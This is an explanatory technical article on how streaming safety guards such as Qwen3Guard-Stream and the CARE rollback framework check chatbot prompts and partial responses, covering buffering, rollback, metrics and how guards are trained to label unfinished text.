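# Guard checks in streaming text generation: screening the prompt, watching each token, and rolling back or rewriting unsafe output

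## Streaming text and safety guards: the background

A safety guard for a chatbot is a classifier that checks the user's messages, the model's answers, or both, and flags material that breaks the operator's rules. Most chatbots display an answer as the model generates it, so a guard that waits for the complete answer may flag harmful text only after the user has read it. Since about 2025, researchers have built guards that check text during generation, along with systems that briefly hold back the newest words, delete them if the guard flags them, and generate something safer. One such system combines Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard Alibaba released in 2025, with CARE, a framework from the same year that deletes and replaces flagged text.

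### How a model generates text

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. At each step, the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The part of the response generated so far is called the prefix.

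*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) describes the two phases of generation. During "prefill", the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of its answer. During "decode", it produces the remaining tokens one at a time until it generates a special token that marks the end, so the complete answer can't be checked before then.

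Each new token depends on everything before it. To predict the 1,000th token, the model needs information from the previous 999, and recomputing all of it at every step would be very slow. Hugging Face's *Caching*, a page in the documentation of a popular software library for running models, explains the remedy. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process token t, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to t, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

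attention(t) = softmax(q_t · [k_1, …, k_t] / √d) × [v_1, …, v_t]

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax converts scores into positive weights that add up to one. A token can draw only on tokens that came before it, so its key and value stay the same however the text continues. The software can therefore store them in the KV cache ("key-value cache") and reuse them. Prefill fills the cache with entries for the prompt. Each decoding step then reads the entire cache, as *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes, and adds one new entry per layer. With the cache, the attention work for a single step grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to the square of the length.

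The cache also makes it possible to remove text with little computation. If the software deletes the last 20 tokens and their cache entries, the older entries are still correct because they don't depend on later tokens. The model can continue from the earlier point without reprocessing the prompt.

### Why products show text as it arrives

Streaming means sending each token, or each small group of tokens, to the user as soon as the model generates it. In a sample from OpenAI's developer guide, a joke about atoms begins with "Why", "don't" and "scientists", each sent in a separate message. Without streaming, the user waits for the whole response, which can take tens of seconds according to *Andes* (2024), a paper on the user's experience of streamed text.

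Once text starts to appear, it only has to arrive at least as fast as the user reads. Agrawal and colleagues put typical reading speed at about 6 tokens per second, while *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives a generation speed of about 60 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-4o. At those rates, a 600-token answer takes 10 seconds to generate and 100 seconds to read. According to *Andes*, delivering text faster than the user can read does not improve the experience.

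This leaves limited room for a safety check. A service that continuously holds back the newest 30 tokens delays the start of the text by half a second at GPT-4o's speed, and a steady reader should notice little after that. However, *TokenFlow* (2025), which proposes a quality score for streamed text, subtracts from the score whenever the reader runs out of text and has to wait. Assuming a single reading speed is also a simplification, since many people skim or jump to the end of the answer to copy code.

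### The conflict between streaming and checking

Guards judge better when they have more text. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) make this point in *From Judgment to Interference* about guards trained on complete responses, and OpenAI's guide warns that partial text may be harder to evaluate. *The Streaming Rollback Problem*, a blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example of a check for personal information that receives only the token "john". The check has no reason to flag it, yet the next four tokens may complete an email address. A guard can also raise a false alarm, because a sentence that begins with dangerous medical advice may end with a warning against following it.

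If a guard waits for more text before deciding, the system must either delay the display or show text that no guard has cleared. Software can erase words from a screen, but the user may already have read them or taken a screenshot. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls the period between display and verdict an "exposure window".

OpenAI offers developers both options in its Guardrails software. By default, every check finishes before the user gets any output. In the faster mode, the checks on the answer run while the text streams, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* cautions that violating content "may briefly appear before guardrails trigger". It recommends the default where compliance matters most and the faster mode for low-risk applications. Much of the later research is on methods between these two, which usually delay the display by a few tokens or a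 sentence.

### Guards and what they check

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails, especially against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around it. The guard adds a layer of protection that does not rely on the model's own refusal.

Some guards are separate models, while others are small classifiers attached to the model they protect. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's AAIG group, calls the separate guards "external" and the attached ones "native". An external guard needs only the text, so it can work with almost any chatbot, but the operator has to run a second model. A native guard saves computation by reusing calculations the chatbot's model has already made, but it needs access to the model's internals, and a guard built for one model generally won't work with another.

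A guard can check both the user's prompt and the model's response. The prompt is complete when it arrives, so the prompt check needs only one decision, and the operator can act on it before any of the answer appears. A response check that runs during streaming has to judge a growing prefix of the response, and it may have to make hundreds of decisions about a single answer.

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) treated checking user prompts and checking model responses as separate tasks, because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it. In one of their examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard should pass the question and flag the answer as criminal planning. It should do the reverse when a user makes a harmful request and the model refuses it.

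Operators disagree about how much the prompt check should catch. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, finds two approaches in the data sets that researchers use to test guards. Under "prevent-at-source", the guard blocks a risky prompt even if the model might have answered it harmlessly. Under "trust-but-verify", the guard lets borderline prompts through on the assumption that the answer will be acceptable, so this approach relies much more on the response check.

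### Three schedules for the response check

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking schedule as a list of positions in the response at which the guard runs. For a response of T tokens, a guard that runs once at the end has the schedule (T), and a guard that runs at every token has the schedule (1, 2, …, T). A sentence-level guard runs wherever a sentence ends. For a response with 300 tokens in 15 sentences, the end-of-response guard runs once, the sentence-level guard runs 15 times, and the token-level guard runs 300 times.

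**Checking once at the end** gives the guard the full context, and so the best chance of a correct verdict. It takes little compute because the guard runs only once. But the guard can't intervene during generation, so the operator must either hold back the entire answer or accept that users will sometimes read unsafe text. The model also uses compute to generate text that an earlier check would have cut off.

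A guard can check the text one sentence or chunk at a time. A sentence usually expresses a complete thought, so the guard has something meaningful to judge. In Yu and colleagues' design, a buffer holds tokens until a sentence is complete, and the user receives the sentence only after the guard has cleared it. The user has to wait for the first sentence to be generated and checked. After that, the guard checks each sentence while the model generates the next.

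Other systems split the text into chunks of fixed length. An example in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* uses chunks of 200 tokens and gives the guard 50 tokens of earlier context, so that it can recognise a violation that spans two chunks. Longer chunks give the guard more context but delay its verdict. If the service displays each chunk before checking it, longer chunks also let users see more unchecked text.

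When an answer is checked in chunks, a guard built for complete text has to process it again from the first word at every check. With 32-token chunks, a 320-token answer needs ten checks, and the guard processes 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens in total. Guards built for streaming avoid this by keeping their earlier results and processing each token once.

**Checking at each token** gives the earliest possible warning, and the operator needs to hold back very little text. However, the guard can't see future tokens, and *FreoStream* (2026) says this causes it to block sensitive but harmless text and miss some jailbreak attacks. Yu and colleagues add that verdicts on fragments tend to be unstable. The guard must also keep up with the model, or it will delay the stream.

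A guard can fall between these schedules. PGuard, for example, can compute a score only once every few tokens, because harmful content typically takes a phrase or a passage to emerge. Versions of PGuard that keep a running summary of the text still update it at every token, so the next score takes the skipped tokens into account.

### Safe, controversial and unsafe

A guard typically computes a probability for each label, and a threshold or a rule turns the probabilities into a verdict. Llama Guard has two labels, safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, and its technical report defines the three as follows:

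- Safe content is generally acceptable in most situations.
- Controversial content may or may not be harmful, depending on the context or on the policy of the application.
- Unsafe content is generally harmful in most situations.

The middle label lets operators with different rules use the same guard. Operators count controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. A homework helper for children might run in strict mode, and a tool for crime novelists in loose mode.

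The choice also affects how well a guard scores in tests, because people label test data under different policies. According to the Qwen team, strict mode better matches the Aegis data set, whose labels follow a stricter policy, while loose mode better matches OpenAI's more permissive moderation data. A guard with only two labels will look too lenient on Aegis or too harsh on OpenAI's data, which may have little to do with how well it understands the text.

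### Measuring a guard

Suppose a guard checks 1,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe. It flags 120 responses, 80 unsafe and 40 safe. Researchers usually describe this result with four numbers.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged responses that are really unsafe: 80 / 120, or about 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of unsafe responses that the guard flags: 80 / 100, or 80%. The other 20 are misses.
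- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives about 0.73. It is high only when precision and recall are both high. Many papers multiply it by 100 and would print 73.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of safe responses that the guard flags: 40 / 900, or about 4.4%. Each of these is a false alarm.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common unsafe responses are. Suppose the same guard, with the same recall and false-positive rate, checks 1,000 responses of which only 10 are unsafe. It catches 8 of them and wrongly flags about 44 safe ones, so precision falls to about 15% and F1 to about 0.26. A guard can therefore have a high F1 on a test set full of unsafe text, yet the large majority of its flags can be false alarms in a service whose users are mostly harmless.

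Streaming complicates the count further because one response receives many verdicts. Yu and colleagues define a streaming false-positive rate as the share of safe responses that the guard flags at any prefix. A guard that passes a complete safe response still counts as wrong if it flagged that response halfway through. F1 also doesn't account for timing. A flag on the tenth token and a flag on the last token both count as catches, even though the user may have read everything by the last token.

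### From complete text to partial text

Early chatbot operators could use moderation tools built for social media and other websites, but Inan and colleagues found these a poor fit, partly because the tools did not distinguish between users and chatbots. Their Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was a language model trained to classify prompts and complete responses. Similar guards followed in 2024. Some developers were already running full-text guards on unfinished answers, a practice that Li and colleagues trace to two companies, Protect AI and Guardrails AI, in 2023. Those guards had been trained on complete text and tended to stop harmful answers late. Guards built for partial text became common in 2025, including Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor in June and Qwen3Guard-Stream later that year.

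## The checking loop, step by step

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls its method of deleting and replacing flagged text "detect-rollback-intervene". The loop starts when the model begins its answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream can also check the prompt, so a system that combines the two starts by checking the prompt.

In the pseudocode below, b is the number of tokens the software keeps hidden from the user, c is the number of tokens between checks, and N is the maximum number of rewrites.

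```
 1  check the prompt with the guard
 2  if the verdict calls for a refusal: send the refusal and stop
 3  choose strict or loose mode for the response check
 4  text = empty; attempts = 0
 5  repeat:
 6      generate one token and add it to text
 7      show the user everything except the newest b tokens
 8      if c tokens have arrived since the last check, or the answer is complete:
 9          check the prompt and text with the guard
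10          while the guard confirms that text is unsafe and attempts < N:
11              delete the newest b tokens from text
12              move the model's KV cache and the guard's state back to match
13              rewrite: generate b replacement tokens
14              attempts = attempts + 1
15              check the prompt and text with the guard again
16          if the guard still flags text: apply the fallback
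17  until the answer is complete
18  show the remaining hidden tokens
```

The meaning of "confirms" in line 10 varies. CARE acts on a single verdict, while the Qwen team required two flagged tokens in a row when testing Qwen3Guard-Stream. Without the check on the complete answer in line 8, up to c − 1 tokens at the end would reach the user unchecked.

### Checking the prompt

The service sends the prompt to the model and the guard at the same time. The guard reads the whole message and returns one of the three labels. For any label other than "safe", the guard also returns a category, such as violence, self-harm or jailbreak. The guard can't block anything itself. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the software around the model and the guard (the "upper-level framework") decides whether to interrupt the conversation.

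In the workflow that Qwen published with the release, that software either lets the conversation proceed or halts it. An operator can add a third option of continuing under stricter checks. For example, if the guard labels a prompt "controversial", the software could switch the response check from loose to strict mode, check more often, or hide more tokens. This option suits a question about dangerous doses of a medicine, which a nurse and a person at risk might phrase in the same way. The software can also use the category to tailor a refusal, such as by including a helpline number when the topic is self-harm but not when it is copyright.

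The model and the guard receive the prompt at the same time, so the model can start generating before the guard's verdict arrives. The early tokens stay hidden in the buffer, so the verdict only has to arrive before the model generates token b + 1. With b = 40 and a speed of 60 tokens per second, the guard has about two-thirds of a second. That should be enough for a small guard. İSKİ, Istanbul's water utility, published a compressed version of the 4-billion-parameter model and reports in *Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B-bnb-fp4* that one classification takes about 30 milliseconds. If the verdict leads to a refusal, the software discards the hidden tokens, wasting only a little computation.

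### Generating into a hidden buffer

After the model has generated t tokens, the user can see the first t − b, and the buffer holds the last b. Once the buffer is full, each new token moves the oldest buffered token to the screen. With b = 40, the user sees nothing until the model generates its 41st token, and the display then stays 40 tokens behind the model.

The guard reads the user's question and the whole answer so far, including the hidden part. Hu and colleagues write the answer at time t as

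r(t) = Stream(t) ⊕ Buffer(t)

where Stream(t) is the text on the screen and ⊕ joins the two pieces. The guard's verdict, G(q, r(t)), is 1 if the answer to question q is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The guard needs the visible part because the last 40 tokens may look harmless by themselves. An instruction to heat a mixture gently for ten minutes could come from a recipe for custard or for something much worse.

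CARE's guard is a 13-billion-parameter classifier that reprocesses the text from the beginning at every check, so checking each token would take too much compute. Hu and colleagues instead run a check after every b/2 new tokens, which is every 20 tokens when b = 40. A 600-token answer then requires 30 checks.

With this spacing, the guard checks each token twice before the user sees it. Token 95, for example, reaches the screen when the model generates token 135. The guard checks it at token 100, with five later tokens for context, and again at token 120, with 25.

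### Rolling back and rewriting

Suppose the check at token 120 flags the answer. The software deletes tokens 81 to 120 and their entries in the model's KV cache, and the model continues from token 80.

CARE always deletes the whole buffer. If the unsafe passage began at token 95, the software also deletes 14 harmless tokens, from 81 to 94. A token-level guard reports which token it flagged, but cutting the text only from that token onward would be risky. Guards often flag a passage some way after its start, so the cut would often leave the first unsafe tokens in place.

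Next, the model generates b replacement tokens. If nothing else changes, it might produce the same passage again, and it certainly will if the software always picks the most probable token or if the rollback also restores the random numbers from the first attempt. A rewrite therefore usually includes something to steer the model toward different text. In CARE's own method, introspection, the model writes a short criticism of its answer, and this criticism goes into the new buffer.

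The guard then checks the answer with the new buffer in place. If the answer passes, the software stops steering, and normal generation resumes until another check fails.

Users don't see the deletion but may notice the rewrite, although Hu and colleagues call the whole process invisible to the user. In one of their examples, a user wants to find out where a girl lives. The answer contains three apologies that begin "Oh I'm sorry, I just realized", each about an earlier part of the answer that the user may never have seen in full. A fixed rollback can also stop partway through a sentence, so the replacement text may start abruptly.

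Each rewrite also makes the user wait. Hu and colleagues measure the delay in wait tokens: b tokens at the start of the answer, and b more for every rewrite. An answer with r rewrites therefore has

wait tokens = b × (1 + r)

With b = 40, this gives 40 wait tokens for an answer that the guard never flags and 240 for one that needs five rewrites. The measure leaves out the guard's running time but counts every rewrite as a delay, even if the user still has plenty to read. Suppose the model generates 60 tokens per second and the user reads 6. When the model reaches token 120, the user can see 80 tokens and has read about 8 of them. The other 72 will take 12 seconds to read, while generating 40 replacement tokens takes less than one second. The text on the screen stops growing for a moment, but a user who reads at a steady pace won't run out of text.

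### When the attempts run out

With N attempts of b tokens each, the model can generate at most B = N × b replacement tokens. Hu and colleagues used b = 40 and N = 5 in their main experiment, for a budget of 200 tokens. The Qwen team used the same settings when it put Qwen3Guard-Stream into CARE.

If the guard rejects the last rewrite too, CARE records a failure and carries on generating. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the user may then receive a harmful answer, and they suggest a hard refusal as future work. Their description leaves some details open:

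- It does not specify whether the rejected rewrite stays in the answer.
- It does not specify whether the guard keeps checking the text that follows.
- It is unclear whether a second unsafe passage gets a fresh set of N attempts. The description of the loop suggests that it does, but the formula for wait tokens counts rewrites over the whole answer. The pseudocode above also uses a single count.

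An implementer who does not want to show rejected text can delete the buffer one last time and add a fixed refusal. The operator wrote the refusal, so the guard does not need to check it, but it has to make sense after a visible answer that may stop mid-sentence. The software could also end the answer at the last visible token and display a notice, or try a stronger rewriting method once before refusing. Carrying on as CARE does is easier to justify if the guard's label is only "controversial", since the operator may consider that content acceptable.

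A system must also decide what to do if the guard itself fails. In Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, the wrapper for the guard treats text as having failed the check if the guard returns no usable risk level (documented on the page *Qwen3Guard-Stream*). Engineers call this "failing closed". CARE fails open when it runs out of attempts, because it lets the text through.

### How large the buffer must be

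The buffer protects the user only if the guard flags the unsafe passage before the start of it is shown. With b = 40, a check every 20 tokens, and an answer that becomes unsafe at token 95, the outcome depends on which check catches the unsafe text.

| Guard fires at token | Visible tokens | Hidden tokens | Detection lag | Unsafe tokens the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1–60 | 61–100 | 5 | none |
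| 120 | 1–80 | 81–120 | 25 | none |
| 140 | 1–100 | 101–140 | 45 | 95–100 |
| 160 | 1–120 | 121–160 | 65 | 95–120 |

At token 120, the whole unsafe passage is still in the buffer, so the rollback removes it before the user sees any. At token 140, the user has already seen six unsafe tokens.

The general rule follows from the position of the buffer. Let s be the onset, the first unsafe token, and let t be the token at which the guard fires. At that moment the user can see tokens 1 to t − b. Token s is still hidden if

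t − b < s, or equivalently t − s < b

The difference t − s is the detection lag. Unsafe tokens stay off the screen only if the lag is below b. Otherwise, the number that reach the screen is the lag − b + 1. For the guard that fires at token 140, this is 45 − 40 + 1 = 6.

Some of the lag arises because the guard may need several unsafe tokens to detect the problem. Waiting for the next scheduled check adds at most c − 1 tokens. If the guard needs d unsafe tokens, the lag is at most (d − 1) + (c − 1), so the buffer is always long enough when d + c ≤ b + 1. With a buffer of b = 40 tokens and a check every c = 20 tokens, the guard must detect the problem within 21 unsafe tokens. If it checked every token, the limit would be 40. Waiting for a second flagged token in a row lowers the limit by at least one token.

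If the model keeps generating during a check, the guard's running time also adds to the lag. At 60 tokens per second, a 30-millisecond check adds about two tokens, and a half-second check adds 30, which is most of a 40-token buffer. Pausing the model during each check avoids this added lag but slows down every answer, including harmless ones.

The onset is unknown while the software is running, so the software can't test whether the rule holds for a particular answer. An operator would have to measure detection lags on recorded unsafe answers and choose a buffer long enough to cover most of those lags. A longer buffer covers more cases but adds to the delay before the first word of every answer. A 100-token buffer delays it by about 1.7 seconds.

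A leak also makes the rewrite harder. If the guard fires at token 140, the rollback only goes back to token 100. The leaked tokens, 95 to 100, stay on the screen and in the model's context, and the guard checks them again with each rewrite. Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained on examples in which every token after the onset has the same label as the onset, so it may keep flagging the answer even if the new text is harmless. The loop could then use up all its attempts without success. After a leak, it may be better to go straight to the fallback, or to erase the leaked words from the screen and roll back further.

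### Connecting Qwen3Guard-Stream to the loop

CARE's original guard keeps nothing between checks, so deleting the tokens from the text is enough. Qwen3Guard-Stream carries a stored state from each token to the next. Qwen's model card shows how to use it through two functions:

| Function call | Input | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `stream_moderate_from_ids` with `role="user"` | The whole prompt | Judges the prompt and returns the guard's first state |
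| `stream_moderate_from_ids` with `role="assistant"` | The next token and the current state | Judges the answer so far and returns an updated state |
| `close_stream` | The final state | Ends the stream |

Each judgment contains a list of risk levels and a list of categories, and the last item in each list belongs to the newest token. For the prompt, the software uses the label at the token that ends the user's message, because the guard has read the whole message by then.

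After a rollback, the guard's state still includes the deleted tokens. Unless the software corrects this, the guard will evaluate the replacement text as a continuation of the unsafe passage. The sample code has no call that removes tokens from the state. The Qwen team's account of its CARE experiment gives the buffer length and the number of retries, but not how the team rolled back the guard.

An implementer could cut b tokens from the guard's own cache, just as the software does with the main model's. Another method is to save a separate copy of the guard's state at each check, since the next call may change the original. The simplest method is to start a new stream and process the prompt and the visible text again. A transformer can process known text in parallel, which takes less time than going token by token. İSKİ classified 1,000 samples in 78 seconds with one pass each and in 6,224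 seconds token by token, and both methods gave the same labels.

Any record of recent flags needs the same treatment. If the software acts on two flagged tokens in a row, it has to clear the flag on any token it deletes. Otherwise, a single flag at the start of the rewrite would trigger another rollback.

**Different tokenizers.** Qwen3Guard-Stream takes token numbers from the Qwen3 vocabulary as input. Another model may split the same text into different tokens and number them differently. For such a model, Qwen says to convert the text into Qwen3's tokens and feed them to the guard one step at a time.

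Streaming is awkward when the main model and the guard split text into tokens differently. Suppose the main model generates "guard" and then "rail", but the guard's vocabulary has a single token for "guardrail". If the software passes on "guard" at once, the guard receives an unusual split of the word. If the software waits to see whether the word continues, the verdict comes later. The token counts will also differ, so deleting 40 of the model's tokens may mean deleting 36 or 45 of the guard's. The software has to match the two sets of tokens by their position in the text.

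The loop can call the guard for each token or for several at once. Qwen's example for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, sends the answer in chunks of 8 tokens, though developers can change the number. It gives each conversation a request ID and marks the request as "resumable" to signal that more text will follow. The guard still returns a label for every token in the chunk. Compared with checking at every token, using 8-token chunks delays the verdict by at most seven tokens and needs an eighth as many calls.

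Chunking also affects a rule that triggers on two flagged tokens in a row. If the last token of one chunk and the first token of the next are both flagged, the software detects the pair only if it saved the earlier token's label.

Qwen's published sample code only prints a label for each token or chunk. It does not wait for a repeated flag, stop the main model or delete any text. The README in Qwen's repository has the same demonstration and links to separate code for evaluating the guard. A developer who copies the sample gets a monitor but still has to build the rest of the loop.

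İSKİ's page adds a short loop that stops the main model at the first "Unsafe" label. The loop ignores "Controversial", so it effectively runs in loose mode. It also has no second-token rule and no rollback, so one mistaken label is enough to cut off a harmless answer. Mozilla.ai's wrapper uses the same guard on finished answers. It feeds the answer in token by token and reports the most severe label it finds, so one mistaken label can also fail a whole answer. By default, it counts "controversial" as a failure.

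Running the guard on a busy service may take more work. İSKİ's undated page lists the guard as unsupported in vLLM, a widely used server program, and as supported in SGLang only through a separate version of the code. Both İSKİ and Mozilla.ai warn that the guard's code does not work with version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library. Hu and colleagues ran CARE on a single GPU, generating one answer at a time. A commercial server usually generates answers for many users together, so to use CARE it would have to shorten one user's cache while the other answers continue.

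### Rolling back only once

Hu and colleagues also designed a version of the loop that uses less computation, called the single-intervention variant. It starts the same way, with a hidden buffer and regular checks. When the guard first flags the answer, the software deletes the buffer and moves the cache back. It then steers the model for the rest of the answer and doesn't call the guard again.

The steering method must be able to stay active. Hu and colleagues tested the variant with contrastive decoding, which changes the model's next-token probabilities at every step.

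If the guard checks a 600-token answer every 20 tokens and flags the text at token 120, the variant makes six checks. The full loop makes 31 if the first rewrite succeeds: the same six, one for the rewrite, and 24 for the remaining 480 tokens. If the guard never flags the answer, both versions make 30 checks, so the variant saves computation only on flagged answers, which should be a small share of the total in most services.

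Skipping further checks after a rollback can also reduce the user's wait, because the software can show each new token as soon as the model generates it instead of waiting for a buffer to fill.

The variant depends heavily on the steering, because nothing will catch the model if it returns to the harmful subject later in the answer. False alarms also do more damage, because each one changes the whole rest of the answer, compared with about 40 tokens in the full loop if the guard accepts the first rewrite. A user who asks for a long, harmless explanation could receive most of it from a model that the software is steering unnecessarily.

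## How a guard learns to judge an unfinished response

Most safety data sets give one label to each complete response. A streaming guard has to judge the response after every token, so a 300-token response needs 300 labels, and the data set supplies only the last. Developers fill in the other 299 in different ways, and not all of them define "unsafe" the same way.

An unfinished response can be hard to judge because a harmful answer may start the same way as a harmless one. In an example from Li and colleagues, the answer first explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities. It then continues, "However, for those who are determined to pursue this criminal activity", and gives a step-by-step guide.

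The simplest way to label prefixes is to give each one the full response's label. Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever the full response is unsafe. This method also mislabels much of the later text. In Li and colleagues' data, a language model judged fewer than half of the sentences in harmful responses to be harmful.

Copying the final label to every prefix in effect teaches the guard to forecast that label. For example, "The" begins both safe and unsafe responses. If half the training responses that start with "The" are unsafe, the guard learns to give that prefix a score of about 0.5. But a longer prefix usually occurs only once in the data, so its label reflects a single outcome that could easily have been different. Kavumba and colleagues note that Constitutional Classifiers, a 2025 system from Anthropic, learns from final labels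 in this way.

The opposite shortcut is to train the guard only on the last token of each response. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this teaches the guard to be right only at the end, which encourages late alarms.

### The two heads of Qwen3Guard-Stream

The Qwen team built Qwen3Guard-Stream from its Qwen3 language models. For each token, the final layer of such a model produces a hidden state h, a list of numbers that summarises the text up to that point. The team attached two "heads" to this layer, which are small sets of weights that turn h into a verdict. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these formulas for the response head:

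```
x_r        = LayerNorm(W_r-pre · h)
risk_r     = softmax(W_r-risk · x_r)
category_r = softmax(W_r-cat · x_r)
```

Each W is a table of weights the guard learns in training, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range. The second line gives the probabilities of "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and the third gives those of the harm categories. The prompt head has the same three lines with its own weights (W_q-pre, W_q-risk and W_q-cat), so the guard can apply different standards to prompts and responses.

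Because the guard's transformer computes each token's representation from only that token and earlier ones, one pass over a complete training response produces a valid prediction for every prefix.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the guard gave to the correct label. A guard that gave the correct label 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one that gave it 10% has a loss of 2.30. The prompt loss counts only the prediction at the token that ends the user's message:

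L_q = L_q-risk + L_q-cat

The response loss averages the predictions at all T tokens:

L_r = (1/T) × Σ (L_r-risk(t) + L_r-cat(t)), for t = 1 to T

For safe text, the team leaves out the category terms, since there is no harm to categorise.

This average penalizes small timing errors only lightly. Suppose a 300-token response becomes unsafe at token 95 and the guard switches its verdict at token 105. The guard is wrong on 10 of the 300 tokens, so the delay adds little to the loss, even though 10 tokens is a quarter of CARE's 40-token buffer.

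### Finding the first unsafe token

To compute the response loss, the Qwen team needed a label for every token. It started with responses that already had the label "unsafe" or "controversial" and searched each one for its onset:

1. Several language models continue each prefix, producing a number of complete responses.
2. Qwen3Guard-Gen, a related guard for complete text, judges these responses. The prefix passes this test if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial. With 20 continuations, that means at least 17.
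3. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to predict what comes next.
4. The onset is the first token at which both tests find the text unsafe. That token and all later ones get the response's original label, and the earlier tokens count as safe.

The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotations in a pilot experiment. The third step is needed because some models will produce harmful text from almost any opening, so the second step's continuations alone could put the onset at a harmless word.

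The method needs a lot of computation. Labelling one 300-token response with 20 continuations per prefix would take 6,000 continuations, though the team does not say how many it used per prefix. The labels also contain the errors of the models that produced them. If Qwen3Guard-Gen is too lenient on a subject, Qwen3Guard-Stream will probably learn to be too lenient on it as well.

Even the "controversial" label came from models. The team split its data in half and trained two guards on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one stricter than the other. Both then judged the other half, and the team labelled text "controversial" where they disagreed. Their disagreement is only an indirect sign that people or policies would disagree about the text.

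Human labels would not reliably identify the exact token at which a response becomes unsafe either, because annotators often disagree about it. For its timing test, the Qwen team asked people to mark the first unsafe sentence instead.

### Forecasting harm

StreamGuard, the guard that Kavumba and colleagues presented in April 2026, also learns from continuations but doesn't look for an onset. Its score for a prefix is an estimate of how harmful the finished response is likely to be. The ideal value is

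V*(x, y≤t) = E[ O(x, y≤t ∥ ỹ) ], with ỹ drawn from q(· | x, y≤t)

Here x is the prompt, y≤t is the response up to token t, ỹ is a possible continuation, and ∥ means concatenation. O is a judge that scores the completed response from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The distribution q gives the probability of each continuation, and E is the average over all continuations, weighted by q.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, because the number of possible continuations is enormous. Kavumba and colleagues use a Monte Carlo estimate, which means that they sample M continuations and average their scores:

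v̂_t = (1/M) × Σ O(x, y≤t ∥ ỹ_m), for m = 1 to M

In the main set-up, four language models (two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5) generate four continuations each, and Qwen3Guard scores all 16. If 12 get a score of 1 and the rest get 0, the target is 0.75. With so few samples, the target is typically off by about 0.11, but these errors partly cancel out over many training examples.

StreamGuard turns the hidden state into a number between 0 and 1, and training pushes that number towards v̂_t. At the last token there is nothing left to forecast, so the target is the data set's own label. To save computation, the team labelled long responses densely near the beginning and more sparsely after that.

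Each target is attached to a piece of text rather than a token number, so the same data can train guards that split text into tokens differently. Kavumba and colleagues trained guards based on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on it. An onset label is harder to transfer because it refers to a position in one tokenizer's sequence.

The targets depend on which models write the continuations. Models that refuse too readily make dangerous prefixes look safe, while models that comply with everything lead to high scores for any answer to a harmful question, even one that so far contains only the word "The". Kavumba and colleagues mix several models partly for this reason, but the mixture may still behave quite differently from the chatbot the guard will protect.

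### "Already unsafe" or "likely to become unsafe"?

The Qwen team and Kavumba et al. collect similar evidence but use it differently. Qwen uses the continuations as a first test, and a prefix that passes is still labelled "safe" unless the text so far is harmful in itself. StreamGuard uses the average over the continuations as its answer. The table applies both methods to the poaching example, with invented numbers.

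| Text so far | Continuations judged unsafe | Judgment of the text alone | Qwen's label | StreamGuard's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Poaching is illegal" | 30% | safe | safe | 0.30 |
| … up to "for those who are determined" | 90% | safe | safe | 0.90 |
| … up to the first usable instruction | 100% | unsafe | unsafe | 1.00 |

The methods give different results for the second row, where the text contains no instructions yet but most continuations will include some. Kavumba and colleagues give a clearer example, "To build a bomb, first you must". An onset detector may pass this because the text does not yet contain an explicit violation.

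The best argument for detecting an onset is that the operator acts on text that exists. A reviewer can point to the offending words, and a developer can correct the label if they are harmless. A forecast is harder to check because it concerns text that the model may never write. Even if the guard is perfectly calibrated, half of the prefixes that score 0.5 would have led to a safe response, so an operator who intervenes at that score will cut off many answers that were about to turn into a refusal or a warning.

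A forecaster can fire before unsafe text begins, and when it does, the user sees none of that text even if the buffer is very short. An onset detector is designed to fire only once the unsafe text has started, so any delay in recognising the harm uses up part of the buffer. Forecasting also doesn't require annotators to mark exactly where a response becomes unsafe, which they find hard to do.

Whether a guard should forecast harm or wait for it to appear depends partly on what happens after an alarm. If the system ends the answer, a premature alarm deprives the user of the whole answer, which favours waiting. If the system rewrites a passage, the same mistake wastes only about 40 tokens, so the case for forecasting is stronger. However, a rewrite may not lower the guard's score, because after a harmful question, harm can remain the most likely outcome until the new text clearly turns into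 a refusal.

*FreoStream*, from June 2026, instead uses prediction to avoid blocking safe responses too soon. It starts with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which sometimes flags a sensitive word too early. For example, it may block "how to overdose" at the last word even if the answer is about preventing overdoses. When the guard flags a token, FreoStream starts a second copy of the model with a small add-on called an adapter. This copy writes a short summary of what will probably come next, reasons about the text and the summary, and gives its own verdict. FreoStream blocks the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

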